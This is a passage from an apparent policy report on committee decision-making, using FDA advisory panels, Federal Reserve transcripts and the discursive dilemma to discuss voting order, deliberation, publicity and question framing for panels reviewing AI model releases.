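Letting the best expert vote first makes matters worse. If Ann is even slightly more reliable than Bob, he follows her when they disagree instead of tossing a coin. Everyone else follows her too, so the whole vote rests on her reading alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, and that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar. This order has a limited benefit, since a cascade will usually start anyway unless the later voters know more than all the earlier ones combined.

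Cascades are also easy to end because they start on slight evidence. If, after Carol's vote, an official reported one new unfavourable finding that was as reliable as any member's reading, Dan would go back to voting on his own reading.

In the model, members see one another's votes but not the reasons for them. If Carol could also learn what Ann and Bob had read, evidence would keep accumulating, and the late voters in a large group would almost always be right. FDA members had talked for most of a day before they voted, and they could give reasons with their votes. However, Urfalino and Costa found that many gave none, and that those who did usually mentioned a single consideration without saying why it outweighed the others. FDA committees therefore lay somewhere between sharing only votes and sharing all their evidence. The size of the change after 2007 also suggests this. With simultaneous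 voting, the share of unanimous votes falls by about 70 percentage points in the example, while in the FDA's committees it fell by about 19.

### When the order makes no difference

Carol approves because she wants her own vote to be right. If she cares instead about the panel's decision, she reasons differently, and the cascade might not start.

She then has to consider when her vote would change the outcome. On a panel of seven that decides by majority, with two approvals already cast, it does so only if three of the four remaining members refuse and one approves, which splits the other six three to three. If all six vote on their own readings, those readings cancel out and hers should settle the question. So she follows her own reading and votes to refuse, and the two approvals she has heard give her no reason to change her vote. This is the same reasoning about decisive votes as in the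 previous section, but here it leads members to vote honestly.

In *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, Dekel and Piccione studied symmetric choices between two options. They proved that any symmetric equilibrium of simultaneous voting in which votes convey information is also an equilibrium when members vote in turn, whatever the order. Under a unanimity rule, the full set of equilibria is essentially the same for every order.

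The theorem shows that members can vote in turn without herding, but not that they will, because the same vote may have other equilibria in which later members follow earlier ones. It also does not determine how a member should vote once her vote cannot change the outcome. In 2001 the last member to vote on Kineret, an arthritis drug, remarked that the count stood at 5 to 2 and that "my vote won't swing the balance". He found it hard to decide and eventually joined the majority.

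FDA panel members have both motives. They want the agency to reach the right decision, but their votes are only advisory and are recorded under their names. A member who thinks about her own record has the same reason as Carol to go along with the others. We therefore can't determine from theory alone how much herding there was.

### How much herding there was

The influence of earlier votes on later ones is hard to measure, because members who agree may have seen the same clear evidence, and transcripts don't show when a member silently changes her mind before her turn. The transcripts do contain a few admissions. At a 2003 meeting on the lung drug Ariflo, one member thought the right answer to a safety question was no, but said yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". Urfalino and Costa found 15 votes that members switched, ten of them when a committee voted again on the painkiller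 Bextra. The switches during voting mostly followed somebody's comments or further discussion, so they are poor evidence that members were copying votes alone.

Newham and Midjord tried to infer those hidden changes statistically. They collected 10,466 yes and no votes on 813 questions from 1996 to August 2014. Committees had voted sequentially on 375 of the questions and simultaneously on 438. The share of unanimous results fell from 48 per cent under sequential voting to 29 per cent under simultaneous voting.

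They then fitted a model to the votes. In the model, each member privately assesses the evidence and votes to approve if she is confident enough. Some members rely only on their own assessment, while others also consider the votes they have heard. Members can't follow each other when they vote simultaneously, so how often they agree in those votes helps to estimate how reliable and how cautious they are. In sequential voting, the yes and no votes should follow no particular pattern if nobody is influenced by earlier votes, but runs of the same vote should appear if some members are. The voting order was unrelated to members' education or to whether they had a standing seat, so the runs are unlikely to come from similar people sitting together.

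Members' readings were wrong an estimated 20 per cent of the time, and an estimated half of the members took earlier votes into account. Yet only about 9 per cent of sequential votes, or about one vote on a committee of thirteen, were herd votes, meaning votes that would have gone the other way if the member had not heard the others. Herd votes were uncommon because the earlier votes usually agreed with the member's own reading or were too evenly split to outweigh it.

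Changing one vote can make a 12-to-1 result unanimous. When Newham and Midjord simulated committees that initially leaned strongly towards approval, this amount of herding raised the share of unanimous votes from 28.5 to 42.6 per cent. That increase equals most of the difference observed in real votes.

Fifty-five per cent of temporary members took earlier votes into account, compared with 38 per cent of standing members. The standard errors are 7 and 6 points, so the true gap may be much smaller. But first-time members were also more likely to vote with the current majority, which suggests that experience makes people harder to sway. Patient representatives were the least influenced, at 32 per cent. A panel that brings in specialists for a single AI model would probably have many first-time members, and would lose the benefit of their knowledge if they deferred to the standing members.

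Newham and Midjord also calculated that simultaneous voting makes the committee's overall judgment more accurate. Under sequential voting, members sometimes herd in the right direction and, more rarely, in the wrong one, and the wrong herds produce the difference. The advantage of simultaneous voting is larger when members' readings are less reliable and when they take earlier votes at face value, forgetting that those voters may have been following others. These results all come from the fitted model and were not checked against how the drugs turned out.

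The model also leaves out discussion. If a member changed her vote because an earlier voter gave a good argument, the model would count the change as herding, even though the panel had learned something.

### What happened to the discussion

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 1,091 votes from 563 FDA committee meetings held from 1999 to 2016. After the FDA switched from sequential to simultaneous voting, the raw share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 to 26 per cent. After adjusting for the product, the committee's make-up and the wording of the question, the share fell from 44.5 to 32.1 per cent.

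The researchers think much of this began before anyone voted. Members who vote in turn can expect to hear at least some of their colleagues' opinions before voting, so they have less reason to ask about them earlier. Asking colleagues what they know takes effort and can expose one's own ignorance in public. When everyone votes at once, a member who hasn't asked has to vote without that information.

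To test this, the researchers measured how widely each discussion ranged. They used a program that represents every word as a point in a space of 100 dimensions, with words of similar meaning close together. The more spread out the points from a meeting are, the more varied its subjects. After the change, the spread grew by an average of about 3.3 per cent per dimension. It shrank slightly in the five dimensions that mattered most and grew in 93 of the other 95, so committees may have kept to the same main subjects and raised more side issues. It is hard to say whether anyone in the room would have noticed the difference.

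After the FDA switched to simultaneous voting, the share of questions that named another voting member rose from 8.0 to 9.9 per cent, and speaking time became more even. Members' language grew more positive and less guarded, and they differed less in how much confidence they projected.

The researchers then estimated how much of the fall in unanimity wider discussion could explain. They multiplied the effect of the new voting method on the breadth of discussion (3.287) by the effect of breadth on the log-odds of a unanimous vote (−0.083), which gives −0.273. With breadth held constant, the new method's effect was −0.247. Wider discussion therefore accounts for 0.273 / (0.273 + 0.247), or 52.5 per cent, of the new method's total effect.

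### Herding or better discussion

Each explanation alone can account for most of the change. Newham and Midjord's simulation reproduces 14 of the 19 percentage points without any discussion among its panel members, while in the calculation from the transcripts, discussion accounts for more than half of the change. The two studies cover different years and different votes, but the shares add up to well over 100 per cent, so at least one is probably too high.

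*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* treats discussion as the more important cause because the remaining effect of the voting method was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence against herding, because the estimate of −0.247 has a standard error of 0.230. The estimate is as compatible with an effect larger than the whole fall in unanimity as it is with no effect.

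The 52.5 per cent figure also depends on wider discussion causing members to disagree. A difficult drug may produce both a wide-ranging discussion and a split vote. If the committees saw more such drugs after 2007, the calculation would attribute to discussion some disagreement that the difficulty of the drugs caused.

The discussion may have widened for a reason other than the incentive to ask questions. In its 2008 guidance, the FDA also advised chairs to draw out every member's views before the vote. Chairs who followed this advice could have made the discussion more varied and speaking time more equal under either voting method.

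Urfalino and Costa offer a third explanation, that the switch from spoken to silent votes mattered as much as the switch from taking turns to voting together. A member with doubts could once say "yes, but" and now has to choose between yes, no and abstaining. In Urfalino and Costa's samples, abstentions rose from 4 of 737 votes to 51 of 1,236. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* counts a vote as not unanimous if anyone abstained, even when all the other answers were the same, so some of the fall in unanimity it reports could come from members who used to say "yes, but" and now abstain. This can't be the main cause, because Newham and Midjord counted only yes and no votes and found a fall of the same size. But some of those members may have started to vote no instead, and neither study can separate that from the end of herding.

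All three explanations favour simultaneous voting, but what else a panel needs depends on which is right. If the problem was herding, voting by button solves it. If the benefit came through discussion, a panel will miss most of it when the meeting before the vote is hurried or dominated. If the problem was that members voted aloud, the authority must also word the question so that a member who would allow a release only on conditions can answer honestly.

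Whatever caused the rise in dissent, most committee members still voted together. In Newham and Midjord's data, the average majority fell only from 87 to 84 per cent. Urfalino and Costa, in their smaller sample, found that unanimous votes fell from 45 to 36 per cent, while non-unanimous majorities of at least three quarters rose from 24 to 35 per cent. Mostly, then, the FDA began to hear from one or two dissenters who would previously have gone along with the rest. That could be valuable on an AI panel, where a specialist may be the only member who understands a particular danger.

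### Whether the drugs turned out better

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* also followed 215 drugs that the FDA approved after a committee recommended them, 70 from before the change and 145 from after it.

| Later event | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Left the market over safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Approved without a boxed warning, received one later | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
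| Approved with a boxed warning, received a stronger one later | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 67 per cent of the drugs they reviewed before the change and 72 per cent after it, so they had not simply become stricter.

Eleven withdrawals are too few to prove much. If the risk of withdrawal had been the same throughout, six or more of them would still fall in the earlier group by chance about one time in ten. The fall in new boxed warnings is much too large to be due to chance.

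Rare harms have also had far longer to emerge for a drug approved in 2000 than for one approved in 2015, which complicates the comparison. The researchers adjusted for this with the Cox model, a standard method that compares how often events happen among drugs that have been on sale for equally long. After this adjustment, new boxed warnings came at about one sixteenth of the earlier rate. That figure should not be taken literally, because it is based on only 20 warnings, but the rate still fell after the adjustment. The estimate for withdrawals still suggests improvement and the one for stronger warnings suggests the opposite, but neither is statistically significant.

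The FDA also decides which drugs get a boxed warning, and its habits may have changed. In the earlier group, 39 per cent of drugs carried a boxed warning from the day of approval, compared with 53 per cent in the later group. If the FDA had begun to put warnings on risky drugs at approval, fewer risky drugs would have remained to receive one later. The researchers would count this as a success because someone had seen the danger in time, but the agency's own reviewers could have seen it without any help from the change in voting procedure.

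The change in majorities was small. If most votes that would have been unanimous under sequential voting became lopsided instead, few recommendations can have switched from yes to no. Simultaneous voting would then have improved outcomes mainly by giving the FDA a fuller discussion to draw on when it decided on a drug and wrote its label. That is plausible, but nobody has traced this effect for particular drugs.

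The main weakness of the causal claim is that every committee changed at the same time, so no group still voting in turn can show what would have happened without the change. The FDA was also revising other committee policies. In March 2007 it proposed tighter limits on members' financial conflicts. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process* describes an October draft on disclosing waivers. On the day the FDA published the final voting guidance, it also announced four other documents meant to improve its committees.

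Some of these reforms could have reduced agreement even without the change in voting. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* reports that a law that effectively excluded members with financial conflicts led to a sharp drop in the members' average expertise. Less expert members misread the evidence more often, so they disagree more often under either voting procedure. But the drop in expertise should also have made their recommendations worse, so it is a poor explanation for the drugs' better record.

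The kinds of cases reaching the committees also changed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FDA referred 55 per cent of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee but only 6 per cent in 2021. If the FDA now keeps its committees for the hardest cases, split votes should be more common.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* answers several of these objections. The researchers adjusted for members' conflicts and professions. They repeated the analysis using only the three years on either side of the change, which leaves out nearly all of the later decline in referrals. They also compared meetings under the same chair, and meetings at which at least three quarters of the members had served both before and after the change. Their results held each time. These checks make it fairly likely that the new voting method itself reduced unanimity. They are less useful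 for assessing the drug outcomes, because eleven withdrawals are too few to divide up this way.

### Where earlier votes still show

Panel members can sometimes see how others vote even when voting is simultaneous. At 23 of the later meetings, members voted by raising their hands, so anyone who hesitated could look around the room first. Electronic buttons prevent this, but the FDA's guidance still allows a show of hands, as well as cards and written ballots.

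Simultaneous voting leaves another gap when a committee votes on several questions in one day, because members hear how everyone voted on the first question before they vote on the second. Unanimity also fell when the researchers counted only the first vote of each meeting. But members of a panel that voted separately on an AI model's biological risks, hacking abilities and safeguards would hear each other's votes twice before the last vote. The panel could avoid this by collecting every ballot before revealing any, provided that no question depends on the answer to an earlier one.

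## Discussion before the vote: when it ends and who hears it

An FDA committee spends most of a day listening and asking questions before a vote that takes seconds. Somebody has to decide when the members have heard enough. The members speak in public, and anyone can read the transcript about a month later. The length of the discussion and its publicity both affect what a panel learns before it votes. The evidence on when to stop comes from a model fitted to FDA meetings. The best evidence on publicity comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose rate-setters learned in 1993 that the public would read their private discussions.

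### Why members disagree about when to stop

Someone deciding alone should ask another question if the answer might change her decision and the delay would do less harm than the mistakes the answer could prevent. On a panel, the answer may also change other members' votes, and the member who asked may not like the result.

*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) models how FDA panels decide when to end discussion and vote. All members hear the same evidence but differ in how bad they think a wrong approval or a wrong rejection would be. After each answer from the company or the FDA's reviewers, the panel either hears another or stops and votes by simple majority. The model can require a majority, two thirds or all of the members to agree before discussion stops.

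Suppose a panel of seven puts the chance that a system is safe at 40 per cent. Three members are more cautious than the middle member and three are less cautious. The middle member thinks approving an unsafe system is as bad as refusing a safe one, so the panel would refuse the system if it voted now. The panel has time to hear one more answer, which will be favourable 70 per cent of the time if the system is safe and 30 per cent of the time if it is unsafe. A favourable answer would raise the chance that the system is safe to 61 per cent, and the panel would approve it.

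The middle member wants to hear that answer. A colleague who considers a wrongful approval nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal does not, because she would still want to refuse at 61 per cent, so the answer can only change other people's minds. In this example, anyone who considers a wrongful approval more than 1.56 times as bad as a wrongful refusal would rather vote at once.

The rule for closing the discussion matters when most members are ready to stop. If the panel puts the chance of safety at 20 per cent, one favourable answer won't change the result, and the middle member has little to gain from waiting for two. A member who would approve at 30 per cent has more to gain, because two favourable answers would raise the chance to 58 per cent and win over the majority. She loses that opportunity if a majority can close the discussion, but if closing it requires everyone's consent, she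 can keep the questions going until time runs out. Canen and Iaryczower show that a panel is willing to discuss over a wider range of beliefs when the closing rule is stricter or when members' views about the two errors differ more.

### What the model found in FDA committees

Canen and Iaryczower fitted the model to 803 questions from 361 meetings between January 2007 and March 2020. They inferred each committee's closing rule from when its discussions stopped. In 14 of the 15 committees, the best-fitting rule required every member's consent to end discussion. The exception, the committee on blood products, required the consent of about five sixths of its members. In effect, a member with an unanswered doubt could keep the discussion open, as the FDA intends in its advice to chairs.

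But unanimity was the strictest rule the researchers allowed in their estimate, and for all but one committee the estimated cost of delay was also the lowest they allowed. A meeting that kept to its timetable would look much the same, because it too would rarely end early, so the estimate doesn't show that members were using a veto.

According to the model, seven of the fifteen committees had more than an 80 per cent chance of making a correct recommendation, and four had less than a 50 per cent chance. Three of those four recommended nearly every good product but rejected few bad ones: the committee on antimicrobial drugs, the committee on endocrine and metabolic drugs, and a group of smaller committees counted as one. The fourth, the cardiovascular committee, rejected the bad products but also many good ones.

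To explain the gaps, the researchers replaced the cancer-drug committee's preferences (how members weighed the two errors), information and meeting length, one at a time, with those of another committee. They repeated this in every possible order and averaged the results. Preferences explained almost all of the weak committees' shortfall. Differences in information mattered much more among the strong committees.

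The researchers also simulated changes to the committees:

- When they cut questioning to almost nothing, the chance of a correct recommendation fell by more than ten percentage points in eight committees. Halving the time usually did harm too.
- When they let a simple majority or two thirds close the discussion, the effect was small and usually negative.
- When they replaced the members with government scientists, or with researchers from the ten top-ranked research institutions, recommendations often improved slightly.

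The first result is notable because members have the briefing documents before the meeting. Canen and Iaryczower found that answers to members' questions were more informative than the prepared presentations, and less favourable to the product. They suggest that presenters have less control over the agenda when they have to answer questions.

The rule for ending discussion made little difference because members of the same committee usually agreed on how to weigh the errors in a given case. It would probably matter more on an AI panel that deliberately seats people with opposing views of the risks.

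In this model, "discussion" means asking the company and the FDA questions. Members have nothing to tell each other because they all know the same things. The simulations therefore support giving a panel time with the developer and the people who tested the system, but they can't measure how members benefit from arguing among themselves. The evidence for that benefit is the wider discussion that followed the FDA's switch to simultaneous voting.

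### How far "correct" depends on the model

Canen and Iaryczower judged whether recommendations were correct by what the presenters said, not by what later happened to patients. They trained a program on the reasons members gave for their votes, so that it learned which phrases go with yes votes and which with no votes. The program scored what the presenters had said, in blocks of 300 terms. From these scores, the model estimated how likely each question was to belong to a favourable or an unfavourable group, and the favourable group was assumed to contain the products that deserved approval. An approval therefore counts as "correct" if the presenters' language was, on the whole, similar to the language members used to explain yes votes.

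This method gives some strange results. The model estimates that only 10 per cent of the questions before the endocrine and metabolic committee deserved a yes, but the committee said yes to 71 per cent, so by that estimate most of its yes answers were mistakes. The estimate has a standard error of 32 percentage points, however, and the same committee would look much better if half the products had deserved approval.

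The conclusion about preferences has the same weakness. The model estimates members' preferences from the votes that the speech scores don't explain, so it can count evidence that the scores miss as a preference. The scores also predict votes poorly. When the model's estimate of the evidence moves from even odds to 22,000 to 1 in favour of a product, a member becomes only about four or five percentage points more likely to vote yes.

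The ranking of committees is therefore weak evidence about which ones judge well. The finding that questioning helps is more believable, although the model makes any other result hard to get, because every answer carries some information and waiting carries almost no penalty. The data mainly determine the size of the benefit. A report from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, based on a comparison of four federal agencies, also lists enough time for free deliberation among the essentials of good expert advice.

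### The Federal Reserve's hidden transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. When all seats are full, seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve banks join the discussion. Only twelve of these nineteen members vote at any one time.

From the 1970s, staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the minutes were the only surviving record. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Fed chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that the staff had kept nearly verbatim transcripts. Although he had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", the Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to future meetings, with a delay of five years. Researchers can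 therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they expected publication.

The Fed's official votes did not reveal much disagreement. Meade (2005) found that members dissented in 7.5 per cent of official votes under Greenspan, but disagreed about the interest rate in roughly 30 per cent of cases during discussion. Meade cites research that found a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the rate of dissent was 40 per cent in private conferences and 9 per cent in published decisions.

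Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied 72 meetings of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee from 1989 to 1997. Members were less likely to voice disagreement with Chairman Alan Greenspan's proposals after the committee decided in 1993 to publish its transcripts. In a summary for VoxEU, they add that interruptions and off-the-cuff remarks gave way to more prepared statements.

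LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) disputes their interpretation. Disagreement with Greenspan was already low and fell only a little, the period was short, new members were more moderate, and Greenspan may have sought more agreement. The article uses every transcript from 1978 to 2007 to examine how members argued rather than how often they dissented. This distinction is fair because a committee can still reason well when its members dissent somewhat less.

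A longer series also shows less disagreement after the change. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) covers 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chair 29 per cent of the time. Adjusted for economic conditions, the rate of disagreement then fell by about 10 percentage points for the average governor and 4 for the average regional president. The researchers acknowledge that the adjustment is imperfect, and the economy was steadier in the 1990s, so members may have had less to disagree about.

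### Why experts may hide disagreement

Visser and Swank (2007) argue that committee members who care about their reputation want to look united. Outsiders often can't tell whether an expert was right, but they can see whether the experts agreed. Good experts tend to find the truth and therefore tend to agree, so a split suggests that somebody on the committee is not very good.

Suppose a panel has two members, each equally likely to be an able expert, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or a weaker one, who is right 60 per cent of the time. An outsider who learns only that they agreed should raise their estimate of the chance that each member is able from 50 to 56 per cent. If the two disagreed, the estimate should fall to 40 per cent, so a public split damages both members' reputations, including that of the one who was right.

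Levy (2007) showed that concern for reputation can also lead members to take contrary positions more often in public, if they know how good they are. Members who are unsure of their ability have more reason to conform, and they are likely to be newcomers. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) quotes Lawrence Roos, a former head of the St Louis Fed, as saying that a young president with a career to make and a family to feed tends to be "more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

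Hansen and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment by Fehrler and Hughes that found conformity when decisions were transparent. The experiment is useful because it rules out changes in the economy, which might explain the findings from the Fed. But its participants had much less at stake than a central banker whose next job may depend on her reputation.

### Better preparation and less argument

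Publicity may also make members work harder, since the public can see who is unprepared. Hansen and colleagues looked for both effects in the transcripts of all 149 regular meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006. They used a program that sorts words into topics and estimates how much of each speech is about each topic.

The study compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings to separate the effect of publication from that of a changing economy. Newer members have less established reputations, so publication should affect them more.

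Each meeting had two main rounds. In the first, members described the economy, for which they had prepared for weeks. Publication led newer members to cite more numbers and cover more topics in this round than their experienced colleagues, apparently because they had prepared better. In the second, Greenspan set out the policy he wanted and the others responded. Newer members spoke up less often in this round, covered fewer topics and used less language of dissent, so they seem to have argued less.

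To weigh the two effects, the researchers measured how much the topics each member raised influenced what other members discussed later. Newer members gained influence after 1993, especially over Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. That is plausible, but the measure tracks which topics members took up, not whether the committee set better interest rates.

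Iaryczower and colleagues tried to measure the quality of the advice directly. In their model, publication lowers disagreement but makes members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, although it does worse in booms. The main reason is that members suppress their own leanings towards high or low rates to look like impartial experts, which would mean that some of the lost disagreement was only bias.

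This result also depends on how the model estimates which policy was right. The estimate is based largely on the pattern of members' recommendations, and it assumes that members err independently of one another, given the true state of the economy. Greenspan spoke first in the policy round, so if others followed him, the model could wrongly treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Publicity also gave members an audience outside the room. Once publication began, regional presidents recommended lower interest rates when unemployment in their own region was high relative to the national rate. Iaryczower and colleagues found no significant link before 1993. On a public AI panel, someone known as the industry or civil-society member might similarly speak for the people who expect her support.

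### What to publish, and when

The FDA publishes both the discussion and the named votes. Urfalino and Costa asked why nobody had seriously considered secret ballots, even when critics accused members of serving the drug companies. They begin with the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's point that a secret ballot frees a voter from anyone who could reward or punish her for her vote, but has no effect on a voter who gains from the result itself.

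A doctor who hopes a company will hire her for its next clinical trial has a reason to please the company, while a doctor who owns its shares has the same financial interest as the company. Urfalino and Costa argue that the FDA and its critics treated all financial ties as shared interests, like the shareholder's. On that view, secret votes would only hide the bias, while open votes let the public compare each member's ties with her vote.

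A secret ballot would also often reveal how everyone voted, because unanimous votes were common. Another argument is that the committees exist partly to let the public watch how the FDA reaches decisions. These arguments are Urfalino and Costa's reconstruction of what people probably had in mind. The FDA's documents give only the reason mentioned earlier, that it wants to know which expert holds which opinion.

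The argument for secrecy may be stronger in AI. Outside researchers often need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. A panel member who votes against a release might reasonably fear losing that access, even if she owns no shares. But a secret ballot after a public discussion gives her little protection, because anyone who listened can guess how she voted. The authority would have to close the discussion as well to protect her, and outsiders could then check very little.

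Published reasons are a possible compromise. Urfalino and Costa contrast the FDA's committees with the Supreme Court, whose judges deliberate in private and then publish full written arguments under their names. An AI panel could do the same, which would let members try out half-formed ideas and discuss dangerous test results freely. But disagreement may disappear before anyone writes the opinion, as the gap between the court's private and public dissents shows. The authority could reduce that risk by collecting each member's written reasons with her ballot, before anyone knows the count.

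Delaying publication helps protect information that is only sensitive for a time, such as a software flaw that its maker has since repaired. It protects candour less well: the Fed's members knew that nobody outside would read their words for five years, and the newer ones still became more guarded. A longer delay might let panel members speak more freely, but the public would then learn of a panel's mistakes too late to do much about them.

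The authority could also publish only part of the discussion, as the Bank of England does with its meetings on interest rates. At the Fed, publicity helped in the prepared round of discussion but did harm in the improvised one. An AI panel could therefore publish each member's prepared assessment of the evidence and keep the debate that follows private, or release it years later. None of the studies of the Fed or the FDA tested this combination.

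Publishing what happens in a meeting gives members a reason to settle matters beforehand. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they looked only at the regional presidents, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances for such talks. A panel that publishes its debates would therefore also need a rule on private conversations about the case, particularly between the chair and individual members.

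## One verdict, several findings or a probability

A panel whose members hold the same views on the same evidence can give opposite advice depending on which question they vote on. Suppose an authority will permit a release only if both the tests revealed the model's full abilities and the safeguards hold. Three members judge as follows.

| Member | Tests revealed full abilities | Safeguards hold | Release |
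|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | yes | yes | yes |
| Finn | yes | no | no |
| Gita | no | yes | no |
| Result | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 1 to 2 |

If the authority asks the panel whether to release the model, the panel votes against it, but if the authority asks about the two conditions and draws the conclusion itself, it releases the model. This happens without anyone reasoning badly, because Eva and Finn form the majority on the tests, Eva and Gita form the majority on the safeguards, and only Eva accepts both.

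Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call the general version the discursive dilemma and show that it can be worse. If a release must meet three conditions, a three-member panel can pass each one by 2 to 1 even though every member opposes the release, because each member rejects a different condition.

### Why a different voting rule does not solve it

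List and Pettit proved that the fault does not lie with majority voting in particular. They assume that each member answers every question, never accepts both a statement and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from her other answers. They then ask for a voting rule that makes the group equally rational and meets three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of opinions that rational members could hold.
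- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which members hold an opinion, only how many.
- Systematicity: the rule treats all statements alike, so the support that is enough to pass one is enough to pass any other.

No rule can do all this, as the panel of Eva, Finn and Gita shows. Two of them accept that the tests were adequate, two accept that the safeguards hold, and two accept that at least one of these is false. Since the three statements have equal support, the rule must accept them all or reject them all. If it accepts them all, the panel contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, the panel has denied that either condition is false, so it must accept that the tests were adequate and that the safeguards hold, both of which it has just rejected. The proof extends to larger panels, and requiring two thirds or unanimity does not avoid the result.

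A panel therefore has to give something up, and it can give up universal domain if its members' opinions are similar enough. With an odd number of members, majority voting is safe if they can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The middle member is then always in the majority, so the panel's answers are as consistent as hers. A panel whose members differ only in how worried they are would often fit this pattern, but specialists who worry about different things, as Finn and Gita do, would not.

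Giving up anonymity means letting one person decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict. An agency that takes advice and then makes its own decision already has this role.

A panel gives up systematicity when it votes on some statements and derives the rest from them. The authority uses this method when it asks only about the tests and the safeguards. The members must first agree which statements are the premises, and List and Pettit warn that one person's premise can be another's conclusion. For example, someone who is sure that a model this capable cannot be safe to publish may infer that its safeguards are flawed.

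A panel can also leave some questions unanswered. If it votes on k questions and accepts an answer only when more than (k − 1)/k of the members support it, its answers can't contradict each other. With two findings and a verdict, the threshold is more than two thirds, or at least five members out of seven. But five members could accept the tests and five the safeguards, with only three accepting both. The vote on release would be 3 to 4, and neither side would have the five votes it needs. If the authority drew the conclusion from the findings anyway, it would release a system that four of the seven members opposed.

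The remaining options are to accept contradictions, or to accept findings without accepting what follows from them. List and Pettit dismiss both as too irrational to guide action. That is right for a panel whose vote is binding, but a panel that only advises could reasonably report all three results, along with each member's answers, so that the authority can see where the majority judgments conflict.

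### Which vote is more often right

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the two procedures by applying Condorcet's assumptions to each finding. They also assume that the findings are independent of one another and equally likely to be true.

The formulas can be applied to a panel of seven members, each of whom is right about each finding 70 per cent of the time. If each finding is true half the time, the panel makes the right decision in 88.2 per cent of cases when it votes on the findings and in 84.9 per cent when it votes on the verdict. If each finding is true only 30 per cent of the time, so that most systems should be refused, voting on the verdict is slightly better, with 93.6 per cent of decisions right compared with 92.5 per cent.

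The verdict vote does better in the second case because it is more cautious. When both conditions are true, a member who is right about each 70 per cent of the time will accept both only 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). The table shows the share of systems that seven such members would approve, and includes a stricter way of voting on the findings.

| Rule | Both conditions true | One false | Both false |
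|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on each finding | 76.4% | 11.0% | 1.6% |
| Majority on the verdict | 47.8% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Five of seven on each finding | 41.9% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

Adding members makes a panel that votes on the verdict worse at recognising safe systems. A panel of 101 would approve about 42 per cent of them, compared with nearly all if it voted on the findings. Requiring more findings has a stronger effect. If release depended on three findings, a seven-member panel deciding by majority would approve 19 per cent of safe systems by voting on the verdict and 67 per cent by voting on the findings.

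The verdict vote's small advantage depends on using simple majorities, the only threshold Bovens and Rabinowicz considered. In both examples, however the two errors are weighted, either a simple majority or five votes out of seven on each finding does better than a simple majority on the verdict. An authority that wants more caution can therefore raise the threshold for the findings and still learn what the panel thinks of each.

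Those separate answers also help the developer. A panel can refuse an unsafe system for the wrong reason. It might reject safeguards that work and accept tests that missed something, and the developer would then repair the wrong part. In the example, a panel that votes on the findings separately gets both right 76.4 per cent of the time. When the panel votes on the verdict instead, a majority of its members have both findings right 47.8 per cent of the time.

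Voting on findings invites strategic voting, as Bovens and Rabinowicz point out. Suppose Finn, a panel member, thinks the tests were adequate but opposes the release. If he knows that the findings will decide the outcome, he can vote no on the tests as well, and the release fails. He cannot do this when the panel votes on the verdict. Having members explain their votes publicly, as the FDA does, would make such pretence harder to keep up.

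The result also depends on how finely the authority divides the question. Suppose the safeguards hold if either the input filter or the refusal training works. One member trusts only the filter, another only the training, and a third neither. The panel rejects each safeguard by 2 to 1 if it votes on them separately, but agrees by 2 to 1 that at least one works. Whoever drafts the findings can therefore decide the outcome without misleading anyone, which is a good reason to publish the questions and let members object to them before the meeting.

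### A device judged safe and effective, but not worth the risk

On 23 August 2023, an FDA panel considered Symplicity Spyral, Medtronic's catheter for lowering blood pressure by destroying nerves in the arteries of the kidneys. The treatment met its main target in a trial on patients who had stopped taking their drugs, but not in a second trial on patients who were still taking them.

The FDA's *Summary Minutes Circulatory System Devices Panel Meeting* (2023) records the panel's votes on three questions about a device. The thirteen members voted 13 to 0 that it was safe and 7 to 6 that it was effective. They split 6 to 6, with one abstention, on whether its benefits outweighed its risks, and the chair, Richard Lange, broke the tie by voting no.

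Each member's votes were consistent. Six answered yes to all three questions. Another six thought the device was safe but ineffective, and so not worth the risk. The remaining member, Matthew Corriere, accepted that it was safe and effective but abstained on whether its benefits outweighed its risks, because he wanted the FDA to identify the patients who would benefit most.

This conflict is less strict than the one between Eva, Finn and Gita, since a device can be safe and effective but have too small an effect to justify an invasive procedure. Lange, the chair, voted only to break the tie, but said he would have voted no on effectiveness, which would have made that result 7 to 7.

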